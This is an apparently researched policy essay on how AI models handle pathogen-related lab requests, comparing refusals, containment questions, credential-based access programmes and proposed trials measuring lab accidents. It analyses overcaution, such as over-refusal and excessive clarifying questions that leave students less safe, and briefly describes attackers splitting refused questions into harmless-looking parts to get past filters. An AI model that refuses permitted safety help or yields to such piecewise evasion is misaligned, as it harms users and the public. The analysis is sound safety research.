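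*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study that linked the checklist to a 36.6 per cent relative fall in surgical deaths in Scotland, with no similar improvement among non-surgical patients. However, the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, so some of the fall may be due to other parts of the programme.

Ontario's hospitals had a reason to report that they complied with the surgical checklist, whether or not it changed anything in the operating theatre. A student has a similar reason to claim supervision if that answer will get them help. The student also answers alone, without the colleagues who could object to a wrong answer in an operating theatre. The assistant can partly make up for this by giving the student questions to ask the instructor.

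### The student's answers

For the student with the *Salmonella* culture, the assistant might begin with a one-sentence warning about infection and then ask, "Where will you be working with it?" That way, a student who leaves without answering has still seen the warning.

If the student plans to work at home, the assistant can give its main advice without asking further questions. It should ask the student not to open the sample at home, because the people they live with could be infected. It should also advise them to contact their instructor today, say that they have the sample, and ask how the college will get it back. If the sample has leaked or the student feels ill, they should get help immediately and say what the organism is. The assistant should not give a culture method, however careful the student promises to be, but it can offer to help plan a different project with a harmless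 organism.

If the student names a teaching laboratory with suitable equipment, the assistant can ask, "Who will be in the room with you?" If the instructor will be there and the student has already practised with harmless organisms, the assistant could continue, "I'd ask your instructor about a harmless strain first. If it has to be this one, you could show me the course protocol and we can go through it together."

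If the laboratory is suitable but the supervisor is away until Thursday, the assistant should instead say, "The culture should stay closed until a trained person can be with you, because otherwise you'd have to deal with a spill alone. I can draft a message now asking your instructor for a time on Thursday, and we can list what to ask about the room and your training." If the report is due on Wednesday, the assistant can add a request for an extension.

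If the student doesn't know whether anyone will supervise, the assistant should treat that as having no supervisor until the student finds out. If the student replies that somebody will be there after all, the assistant can't tell whether that is true, so it should still advise against working alone and suggest showing the plan to the person named.

### Where a check can fail

An assistant can ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, warns that this can waste users' effort without improving the result. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks with missing information, the most common fault was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models tended to ask too few.

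A sensible rule is to ask only when the answer would change the reply. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) proposes a system that works this way, identifying the plausible answers to a health question and then asking a few questions that would distinguish between them. A hospital technologist who wants to know what protective equipment a BSL-2 room requires should get the answer without further questions.

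Some users will leave when the assistant asks a question, and may carry on with a less careful source. In the earlier worked example, 600 people did the work with the assistant's help, at a risk of 0.002 each. If a containment check drove away 60 of them, and they carried on elsewhere at a risk of 0.004 each, the check would have to cut the risk for the remaining 540 by 11 per cent to keep the total risk from rising. If it drove away 150, it would have to cut the risk for the remaining 450 by a third.

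Nobody appears to have measured how many people would leave a conversation because the assistant asked them questions. Conversations in the final study by Sayres and colleagues were longer with the model that asked more questions, but the team had told participants to spend at least three minutes with each model. A student in a hurry may have less patience for questions.

People who do answer may be falsely reassured. Participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care, whether or not they used a chatbot. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a set of health case studies, a user described being curled up with abdominal pain. The chatbot replied that the symptoms were "likely to be short-lived" and suggested seeing a doctor if they persisted. In another case, which the study describes as rare, a model asked for more information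 before suggesting causes.

A containment check could add to false reassurance, because a student who has answered several careful questions may think the assistant has approved the work. The assistant should say that it is relying on the student's description and has not assessed the room. It should avoid calling a laboratory "safe" or "suitable" on that basis.

Asking about facility, training and supervision cannot work if no one is there to answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave AI agents a tool for asking the user questions and workplace tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. By then, a robot in an automated laboratory could already have opened the culture.

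*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for controlling laboratories in which AI directs experiments and robots carry them out, warns that biological protocols often depend on unwritten knowledge that AI systems may miss. Giving an agent more documents may not help it notice what is missing. Su and Cardie found that models asked even fewer questions when given background passages with the question.

The design in *Safe-SDL* includes explicit authorisation stages, where containment questions would fit naturally. A named person responsible for the laboratory could answer them before any equipment moves. If nobody responsible for the laboratory answers, the agent should not start the work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also calls for named responsibilities and a route to human review, but it treats biosecurity separately from equipment safety, because a device that stops a robot cannot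 stop a model from releasing a harmful protocol.

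## Tying help to verified credentials

Under verified access, the developer or an institution it trusts checks evidence that is harder to invent than a student's claim to have a supervisor. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for biology. Their published checks mainly cover organisations and purposes, which are relevant to misuse, but barely address whether the person doing the lab work can handle a culture safely.

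### Why developers want to know who is asking

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from requests that can't be classified as safe or harmful by content alone. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. A filter that checks only the text of the request has to treat both people alike. The rest of the conversation may contain clues, but the user wrote that too and could have lied.

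Under Wybitul's proposal, the developer and outside specialists sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and decide which credential each one requires. In a pathogen biology example, users need no verification for basic knowledge, proof of identity for CRISPR gene-editing protocols, and a biosafety certification for information about viral surface proteins. When the model begins an answer in a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials. If the required one is missing, it refuses and tells the user which verification is needed. In borderline cases, the system might answer but keep a more detailed log.

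Closing the whole category by default also makes it harder to obtain a dangerous answer in pieces. An attacker can split a question that a model would refuse into several that look harmless, but would need a credential for those too.

Requiring credentials for requests the assistant would otherwise refuse takes no help away from anyone, but requiring them for requests it now answers denies honest users help until they qualify. Wybitul thinks the second kind of check is worthwhile in pathogen biology, and estimates that even a crude rule covering every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85 per cent of an assistant's queries. But most users never ask about pathogens, while for a microbiology student the same rule could cover nearly every question about the course, including how to avoid infection.

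A developer could avoid that by dividing the subject more finely. Wybitul suggests that specialists split work with a BSL-3 pathogen into components, such as procurement, cultivation, purification and use of special equipment, and rate each one separately. They could also rate containment and exposure advice separately and leave it open to everyone.

A government certification for handling dangerous pathogens, one of the credentials Wybitul suggests, is some evidence of competence in the lab. In the illustration, though, it is required for an answer to a question about proteins, which someone could ask without handling a microbe. A student working with a BSL-2 teaching strain would probably not have this certification.

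### Asking institutions to vouch

Developers are badly placed to investigate thousands of applicants. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would give much of the work to the universities, hospitals and companies that employ researchers. They borrow the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify people's identity before serving them, and to watch for suspicious transactions afterwards. Their proposal is for biological design tools, such as models that design proteins, and not for general chat assistants. It has three tiers:

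1. Researchers apply through their institution, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The company or laboratory hosting the tool decides which institutions to trust, and turns away anyone on government exclusion lists.
2. Software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The host can freeze a suspicious design while a person reviews it.
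3. The host watches for activity over time that does not fit the declared purpose. A person, not the software, decides whether to suspend access.

For example, someone developing an influenza vaccine could easily trigger the second tier, because the designs would resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that the designs fit the project and let the work continue. If the same designs came from a user who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes, the mismatch would lead to a closer review.

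To help prevent accidents, an institution can check a researcher's training record and inspect the lab, which a developer can't do. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee. Such a committee could review the project, but its existence doesn't show that it has. The institution vouches only for the researcher's identity, role and purpose.

The proposal gives institutions a strong reason to vouch carefully. A university that repeatedly endorses people who misuse a tool could lose access for all its researchers, and hosts could share lists of those they have excluded. That penalty should not apply to accidents, because laboratories already under-report infections, and the threat of losing a valuable research tool would give them another reason not to report them.

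### Matching the check to the risk

Carter and Butchello (2026) set out a graded version in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation. They drew on interviews with tool developers, funders and other experts. Like Feldman and colleagues, they had specialised biological tools in mind. The checks in their framework depend on which of four risk levels applies and on whether users download the whole model or reach it through a service the developer controls.

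| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

The checks build on one another. To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish that the user has a reason for access, it might hold a video call or check government identification, then look for publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. To confirm that the user has a specific project, it could ask for grant documents or evidence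 of institutional oversight, or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

The framework sets lower requirements for a service because the developer can monitor how people use it and keep the safeguards in place. That makes sense for misuse, but less for accidents. People use most leading chat assistants through the developer's service, so the framework would not require a check of the specific project even for the riskiest assistants. That check is the only one likely to reveal whether anybody has reviewed the work. The two higher levels include a training module where one is available, but it teaches people how to safeguard AI tools against misuse rather than how to work with microbes.

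Carter and Butchello assume a tool supplies only information, and they say tools connected to laboratory equipment may need more oversight. They also note that companies selling synthetic DNA go further than the framework. When an order resembles a sequence from a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for approval signed by its biosafety officer.

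A biosafety officer's signature is much closer to what accident prevention needs. DNA companies have reason to ask for one because they ship physical material. Guiding someone through culturing a pathogen also has immediate physical consequences, unlike predicting a protein's shape, even though an assistant ships nothing. For that kind of request, the DNA companies are arguably the better example to follow.

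### What the working programmes check

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application page for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about safeguards against insider threats: misconduct policies, ways to report misconduct, measures such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for such threats and oversees use of the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

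None of these published terms requires a training record or a biosafety committee's approval. They do restrict use to "institutionally authorized" research, which at many universities would involve a committee. OpenAI can also ask for more documents at any time, so it could check biosafety approval, but the terms don't commit it to doing so. If a student caught *Salmonella* after following the assistant's advice, the university would have to report it under the 24-hour rule only if somebody had also misused the access or broken the terms.

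A second scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, goes a little further. It is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their "biosafety and security controls" and the intended use before it lets models give more detailed dual-use answers, and it still blocks help with weapons. This is the only one of the programmes whose public description lists biosafety as a condition of access. However, the condition applies to the institution, and a student at a university with an excellent biosafety office may not know the office exists.

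OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences research model, to vetted users. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two routes to access. OpenAI pays for access for trusted developers building defences against biological threats, such as Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. It also admits selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions. Both routes depend on the organisation's purpose. OpenAI publishes no requirement that users have bench training, but this matters less than it would for a general assistant because many of the uses it lists, such as modelling epidemics and reviewing literature, carry no risk of infection.

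Anthropic developed its equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. The programme gives life sciences professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with limits adjusted for research and development, while the other safeguards remain. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Mythos and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. When the 5.1 models launched, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos, but Anthropic said it was working to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

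The programme now covers Mythos 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so it can review a vetted user's past requests. A planned alternative would run automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's storage. Neither the launch announcement nor the product page mentions bench training or approval by a biosafety committee.

The student with the *Salmonella* culture loses little by being outside Anthropic's programme, because Fable's fallback model may well help. Professional researchers who want the company's most capable model for their work lose more, as do users of any assistant that simply refuses people without credentials.

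### Why professional standing does not settle purpose

The people in the five misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 were scientists. Scientists can often provide an institutional email address and a list of publications, so the milder checks in NTI's framework might not have stopped them. Such cases may be rare, but they show that a developer should not treat a scientific career as proof of a harmless purpose.

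Comparing a researcher's stated purpose with the institution's mission is a stronger test, but it works only if the institution is honest too. A government weapons programme could give its staff real jobs and publications and a plausible public mission. Even an honest university may not know what its researchers ask an AI assistant.

Verification still helps in such cases, because a named account can deter misuse and gives the developer someone to investigate and cut off. But it has to be combined with monitoring like that in Feldman and colleagues' third tier, which compares what people do with what they said they would do.

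The same monitoring could help prevent accidents. If an account registered to an experienced microbiologist starts asking how to put on gloves, a beginner is probably using it. The developer could then have the assistant add basic safety advice and ask who is supervising. Suspending the account would be a poor response, because the beginner would still have the pathogen culture.

### The student at an approved university

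Suppose the student's university gains access through OpenAI's programme for a research group's vaccine project, and later adds undergraduate teaching to its application. That would be legitimate, since the approved uses include "institutionally supervised scientific education". The student logs in with a university account and asks for help culturing *Salmonella*. The name, university and purpose are all genuine, but nobody has checked whether the student has practised with a harmless strain, and the supervisor is still rarely in the room.

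Even when the first check is careful, access can also spread to people who were not checked. Anthropic's *expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan for research teams in which the head of a laboratory is verified and can then add the other researchers. This is sensible for that plan, which offers free or cheap use of Claude and does not unlock restricted biology. In a programme that did unlock it, the head of the laboratory could give new students access to fuller help without anyone outside the laboratory reviewing their training.

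The verified student could even be worse off than an unverified one. An assistant that limits its public answers might give the unverified student a general explanation, the main hazards and a suggestion to see the instructor. The developer may remove such advice from the verified version because it expects professionals to find it tedious. The verified student would then get a more detailed method with fewer warnings, and might take the university's approved status as permission to start.

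Verification should therefore unlock detail without switching off safety advice. The assistant could reply:

> "I can go into more detail because you're using your university's account, but I can't tell from that whether you've done this kind of work before. *Salmonella* can infect you and the people you live with. Has anyone trained you for this, and is the experiment in your course's approved plan? If you're not sure, I'd keep the culture closed and ask your instructor or biosafety officer."

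This reintroduces a question that the student can answer falsely, though the university could answer it more reliably if the programme asked for the right evidence.

### Credentials that bear on accidents

| Credential | What it can establish | Value against misuse | Value against accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government identification | Who the person is | Some, through deterrence and tracing | None |
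| Institutional affiliation | Where the person works or studies | Some | Low |
| Publications | That the person has done research | Some | Low, since the research may all have been on a computer |
| Training record | That someone has taught the person a particular kind of work | Low | High, if it is recent and covers the task |
| Committee approval for the project | That reviewers have considered the organism, the procedures and the room | Moderate, because it puts the purpose on record | High, if the work follows the plan |

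A useful training record would name the task, the containment level, the date and the person who observed the work. A certificate from an online course shows much less. A degree is not a substitute, because someone can finish a doctorate in computational biology without handling a culture.

Unlike a training record, committee approval is tied to a project, so it can specify the organism, the room and the people allowed to take part. An assistant could compare a request with those details. If the approval covers a harmless strain and the student asks about *Salmonella*, the committee should know about the change.

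The developer would not need to collect these documents. Under an arrangement like the one Feldman and colleagues propose, the university could confirm that a student has current training and belongs to an approved project. The confirmation would expire when the training or the project did. The university would need to tell the assistant only which kinds of work the confirmation covered, and could keep the training file.

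Many projects have no approval to show. For example, the current rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) don't cover class exercises with unmodified strains. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace those rules with a policy covering all biohazards, strengthen the committees' role and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. If NIH adopts the policy, more projects should have an approval that a developer could ask about. But the draft concerns research, so it may not cover teaching, and a college that takes no NIH money might not have to follow it.

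Even the right documents would leave some risk. Most of the infected Canadian workers El Jaouhari and colleagues studied were experienced and presumably had good training records. A training record shows that somebody once taught the right practice, and an approval shows what people planned to do, but neither can show that the student will leave the pen at the bench today.

A developer should never make basic safety advice conditional on a training record, because people without one most need to know how the organism spreads and what the first symptoms are. Requiring a record makes more sense for detailed help with work that would be dangerous in untrained hands.

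### Who cannot qualify

Formal checks favour large, established institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned about bias against newer and poorer organisations, especially in the Global South. A new college may have no publications and little useful information on its website for a reviewer. OpenAI's examples of insider-risk controls include separating the duties of people with privileged access, which is hard for a community laboratory with two volunteers. Students usually can't apply in their own name, because the programmes are largely for organisations and professionals.

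Access can also depend on nationality and location. Anthropic initially limited access to US organisations, which would have excluded the Nigerian researcher who ran into restrictions while designing a Lassa vaccine. OpenAI opened Rosalind Biodefense to qualified applicants worldwide and pays for access for those it accepts, but only for defensive projects. A hospital technologist in a poorer country who needs help with routine diagnostic cultures might not qualify.

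Carter and Butchello would let applicants who lack the usual evidence give a reasonable explanation instead, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge it. Another participant stressed free or low-cost access. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand where the normal certification does not exist. Manual review is probably the most useful of these ideas for a small laboratory, but somebody has to pay for it, and a two-week wait for a decision would be too long for a student with a report due in a few days.

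Feldman and colleagues would also let an established institution sponsor an independent researcher by applying on their behalf, checking them and taking responsibility for oversight. This could prevent accidents better than access alone, since a university that sponsors a community laboratory might also share its biosafety officer. But the sponsor could lose its own access if the outsider misused the tool, so many universities would find it easier to say no. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a possible sign of risk, so a careful amateur could look suspicious just for having no contacts at a university.

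Some people who qualify for verified access may not want it because it links their real name to each question. Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks. A student who has spilled a culture may hesitate to ask about it through an account that the university can inspect. Advice on spills, exposure and symptoms should be available without logging in.

How exclusion affects accidents depends on who is excluded. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 people who ask for help, on the assumption that each does the work once, whatever reply they get.

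| | Trained staff | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 800 | 200 |
| Share who can get verified | 75% | 10% |
| Accident risk with the assistant's help | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Accident risk without it | 0.0015 | 0.008 |
| Expected accidents if the assistant refuses everyone | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Expected accidents if it helps only verified users | 0.9 | 1.52 |
| Expected accidents if it helps everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 |

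Helping everyone would lead to 1.2 fewer accidents than refusing everyone. Verified access would reach 620 of the 1,000 people but prevent only 0.38 accidents, just under a third as many, because most of those 620 were already fairly safe. Verifying the remaining 200 trained staff would prevent another 0.1. Giving the 180 unverified beginners equally protective help would prevent another 0.72. If refusal led many of those beginners to give up the work, the advantage of helping them would shrink and could disappear.

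## Testing whether a policy reduces accidents

Nobody appears to have measured how an assistant's response to a pathogen question changes what people then do in the laboratory. Developers mostly measure the responses themselves, because responses are quick to collect and a grader can score thousands of them without observing laboratory work.

### Measures that stop at the reply

BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal record whether an assistant answered, and OpenAI's safe-completion scores grade what the answer said. Neither kind of score measures what the user then does in the laboratory. A student may still take a lab pen home after reading excellent advice about pens, or may learn a method from a video after the assistant refuses to explain it.

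Counts of blocked requests are even harder to interpret. A student who rewords a question five times can add five blocks, while one who switches to another assistant after the first block adds only one. A falling count could therefore mean that people are asking fewer risky questions or asking them elsewhere. In the worked example of displacement, the count would have shown 1,000 blocked requests while the expected number of accidents rose from 1.2 to 1.8.

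Scoring replies can still rule out bad policies, since users won't learn about the risk of infection from a reply that never mentions it. Marshall and colleagues describe refusal benchmarks and trials with people as complementary, and note that the trials are expensive, slow and ethically constrained.

### The largest laboratory trial so far

The best evidence on what beginners do with AI help comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They preregistered the trial, recording their main outcome before it began so that they could not choose a more flattering one later. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

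The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a BSL-2 laboratory, where nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. Their five tasks represented parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Each task used unrelated, low-risk material, so nobody handled a dangerous virus.

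| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Median attempts needed to succeed at pipetting | 5 | 8 |
| Median attempts needed to succeed at growing cells | 3 | 4 |

On the trial's main measure, only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed all three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

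AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The difference in cell culture was just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7 per cent with AI against 62.5 per cent without). The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

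The paper reports no count of safety errors, spills or exposures. All participants had completed BSL-2 safety training before starting, so even a full count would have described people better prepared than many of the students who caught *Salmonella*. Two of the findings bear on accidents because they affect how much handling people do. People with AI needed fewer attempts to succeed at pipetting and cell culture, which means less handling, but they were also more likely to start tasks and reach the later steps, which adds to it.

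Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out why so few people succeeded at the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Many of them had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used the right ones with the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, so some failures that looked like poor lab technique may have begun with bad advice. The reanalysis also shows why a safety trial needs to observe the lab work itself, since the materials people requested were a poor guide to what they did in the lab.

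### Trials with newer models

No one appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or another model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and did no laboratory work. The report concludes that neither model gave novices material help, but this is weak evidence because the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

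Earlier laboratory studies were very small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues gave a task using *E. coli* to Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no bench experience. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), that pilot had ten participants and showed a trend in favour of AI, while an Anthropic laboratory study had eight participants and found no evidence of a benefit.

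Timing is one reason for the gap. A co-author of the Hong trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The co-author proposes running such trials about every six months to check the faster benchmark tests, and says finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

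### What the results imply for withholding help

The trial compared access to AI with no access, rather than an answer with a refusal. Its models ran without safety classifiers. Participants in the internet-only group could not use other assistants, send emails or post questions, but a student whose request is refused can do all three.

The study does show that withholding AI help would not have stopped many beginners from growing human cells. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and were paid to attend, so the figure doesn't show how many people would persist at home. But a student who has a culture, a lab bench and a deadline is in a fairly similar position to the participants.

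*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may help less when people already have a good written source. AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 to over 17 per cent overall. The exception was a long virology task for which everyone received the key research paper. The AI group scored 0.53 on that task and the internet group 0.58, a difference too small to mean much. If bench work follows the same pattern, a student who already has the course protocol loses little of the method when an assistant refuses, and the assistant's most valuable addition would have been safety advice.

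The null result is a poor reason to start answering the most dangerous questions. The trial tested novices, not experts, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Scale AI, which helped run the computer-based study, reports that refusals did not seem to keep participants from most of the relevant information, so the safeguards of the time may also have had little effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what a future trial showing a fivefold benefit would imply, and they associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows how much a repeat trial could matter for misuse policy.

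### A trial of the four responses

To find out which response prevents accidents, researchers would have to randomise trainees to the responses themselves. Every group would use the same underlying model, so that only the policy differed:

- The refusal group gets a stock notice.
- The safe-completion group gets a limited answer with the hazards, the containment needed and a referral.
- The containment-check group gets questions about the room, training and supervision, and then a reply that depends on the answers.
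- The verified-access group gets full help only if the researchers hold a record of supervised practice for that trainee.

Half of the trainees in each group could do a supervised practice session beforehand. The verified-access group would then include both people who qualify for access and people who don't, and the researchers could see how beginners do when the assistant refuses to help them.

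The exercise would use a harmless organism that trainees agree to handle as if it were *Salmonella*. The researchers would configure the assistant to treat it the same way, because otherwise requests about a harmless strain might never trigger the policy under test. They could add a fluorescent dye that is hard to see in ordinary light but glows under an ultraviolet lamp. At the end of the session, they would use the lamp to check whether the organism had reached a trainee's face, pen or phone.

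Trainees must be free to seek help elsewhere, whether by searching the web, opening another assistant, messaging a friend or asking an instructor, and study laptops would record which of these they tried. They must also be free to stop. Hong and colleagues paid a bonus for completing their study, which suits a test of ability, but a similar bonus here would hide one of refusal's main benefits: that some people give up. Those who do should get the same pay as those who finish. They should also count as people with no breach, because the accident formula counts accidents per person who asked.

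Observers would score containment breaches from video that shows the hands and bench but not the screen. They might record a contaminated glove touching a face, a tube opened outside the safety cabinet, or a coat worn out of the room. Hong and colleagues kept their assessors blind by having two couriers collect the samples and mix the two groups. Researchers could shuffle the video files in the same way. Trainees would know how the assistant had replied to them but need not know what the other groups received.

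### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that a share p₁ of people have an accident under one policy and p₂ under another. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the policies were equally safe, the trial would still show a statistically significant difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so if the assumed difference is real, the trial will detect it four times in five.

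| Outcome | Rates compared | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 2 and 1 per 1,000 | 23,500 | 94,000 |
| Observed breaches | 30% and 20% | 290 | 1,160 |
| Observed breaches, if they are rarer than expected | 6% and 4% | 1,860 | 7,440 |

A trial that counted accidents would need over 600 times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited, while one that counted breaches would need fewer than eight times as many. Each person in the breach trial might attend for only a day or two. By the same formula, groups of 77, the size of theirs, could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in breaches from 30 to about 12 per cent.

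These numbers are minimums. Comparing refusal with each of the other three responses creates three chances of finding a difference by luck. A standard correction for this raises the required size to about 390 people per group.

Students who share a laboratory may also compare replies, so researchers might prefer to give a whole class the same policy. Classmates tend to behave alike, so 20 students from one class provide less information than 20 unrelated students. With classes of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the number of students needed per group rises from 290 to about 570, or 29 classes.

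The table includes a third row because baseline rates are easy to misjudge. Forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet-only group in Hong and colleagues' trial would finish the core tasks, but 6.6 per cent did. A pilot with a few dozen trainees would show whether breaches are common enough for the smaller trial to work.

The cheapest first step would be to add breach scoring to a laboratory trial already being planned. METR's post says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward. Adding a second response policy should be similar, except that it would require more participants.

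### Whether breaches predict infections

Fewer breaches should lead to fewer infections, but not necessarily in proportion, because some breaches are much more dangerous than others. In the Canadian data, 6 of 663 people exposed by inhalation became infected, compared with 7 of 12 exposed by ingestion.

Suppose one policy leads to 40 breaches that release droplets and 2 in which something contaminated reaches the mouth, while a second policy leads to 20 and 4. At the Canadian rates, the second policy would cause about 2.5 infections and the first about 1.5, even though the second has fewer breaches in total (24 against 42).

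Unnoticed exposures almost certainly make the Canadian rate for ingestion look too high. If the true rate were a tenth as high, the second policy would be slightly safer after all. Researchers should therefore report each kind of breach separately and set the weights in advance. If other reasonable weights change the ranking of policies, the trial has not shown which is safer.

People may also behave better when they know someone is watching, as Urbach and colleagues suggested about surgical staff. The tracer reduces this effect a little, since trainees can't see where it has spread. On the other hand, trainees may take less care with a harmless organism than with *Salmonella* because they know it can't hurt them. Both effects should be similar in every group, so they distort the overall number of breaches more than the comparison between policies.

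Researchers could test the link between breaches and infections more directly by scoring breaches in many teaching laboratories, then tracking which laboratories report infections over several years. Studying laboratories after an outbreak would be quicker, but by then they will probably have changed their habits.

### Learning from deployment

Developers already have enough users to study rare events, and they change their policies regularly. A company could introduce a change like Anthropic's August 2026 narrowing of its biology filter at randomly chosen universities first. If ten universities switched each month for four months, the developer could compare accident rates at those that had switched with rates at those still waiting. A rush before exams would affect both groups equally, so the developer would not mistake it for an effect of the policy.

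The developer would also need to know what users did next. A few days after a refusal, it could ask a random sample of refused users whether they went ahead and where they got help. It should ask users who received an answer the same thing, because some people abandon experiments whatever an assistant says. An estimate accurate to within three percentage points needs about 1,070 replies. If only 13 per cent respond, as in the survey of the Maine college class, the developer would have to contact about 8,200 people. Careful people are probably more likely to reply, and a larger mailing can't correct for that, so the developer should also report how far the result could change if those who didn't reply behaved differently.

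Incident reports could provide data on accidents themselves, the most important outcome. Laboratories could add a question to their forms about whether the worker consulted an AI assistant on the task and whether it refused. Canada is a natural place to start because it already requires exposure reports, but its laboratories reported only 71 exposure incidents in the 2024 analysis. If one in ten involved an assistant, there would be about seven cases a year, enough to reveal a dangerous piece of advice but far too few to compare policies.

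Even a developer with many users may have too few to test a policy if most accidents go unreported. If the developer learns of only one accident in twenty, true rates of 2 and 1 per 1,000 people appear as 0.1 and 0.05 per 1,000. Detecting that difference takes about 470,000 people per group instead of 23,500.

The policy can also change the share of accidents that people report. Suppose refused users have 2 accidents per 1,000 and report 10 per cent of them, while users who receive biosafety advice have 1 per 1,000 and report 30 per cent because the assistant told them to report accidents. The recorded rate would be 0.2 per 1,000 after refusal and 0.3 after advice, so the safer policy would look 50 per cent worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting events that are hard to conceal, such as hospital admissions or infections confirmed by public health laboratories, although these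 are even rarer.

### Privacy and who holds the records

Linking a conversation to an accident connects a named person's questions to their health record and possibly to a mistake at work. Removing the name may not be enough, since a small college may have had only one student infected with *Salmonella* that term. It would be safer for the university to keep the incident file and the developer to keep the conversation. With the person's consent, an independent research group would match the two and publish only totals. It should withhold any total small enough to identify someone.

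Keeping less data protects users but makes investigation harder. Anthropic's 30-day default for Mythos data would have been too short in the 2010–2011 *Salmonella* outbreak, when about two months passed between the first sign of a cluster and the discovery that patients had links to college laboratories. A developer could resolve this by letting users save a conversation when they report a spill or an illness, instead of keeping everyone's conversations longer.

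People will also hide accidents if they expect punishment. A student who admits to working alone may fear failing the course, and one whose request was blocked by the filter may fear losing the account. Developers should keep safety follow-up separate from the enforcement of their usage rules and say so in their follow-up messages. Developers also have an incentive not to find or report harm, because a study that links an infection to their assistant's advice could be used against them in court. The results would be easier to trust if an outside group ran the study, registered its analysis plan in advance and had the right to publish whatever it found.
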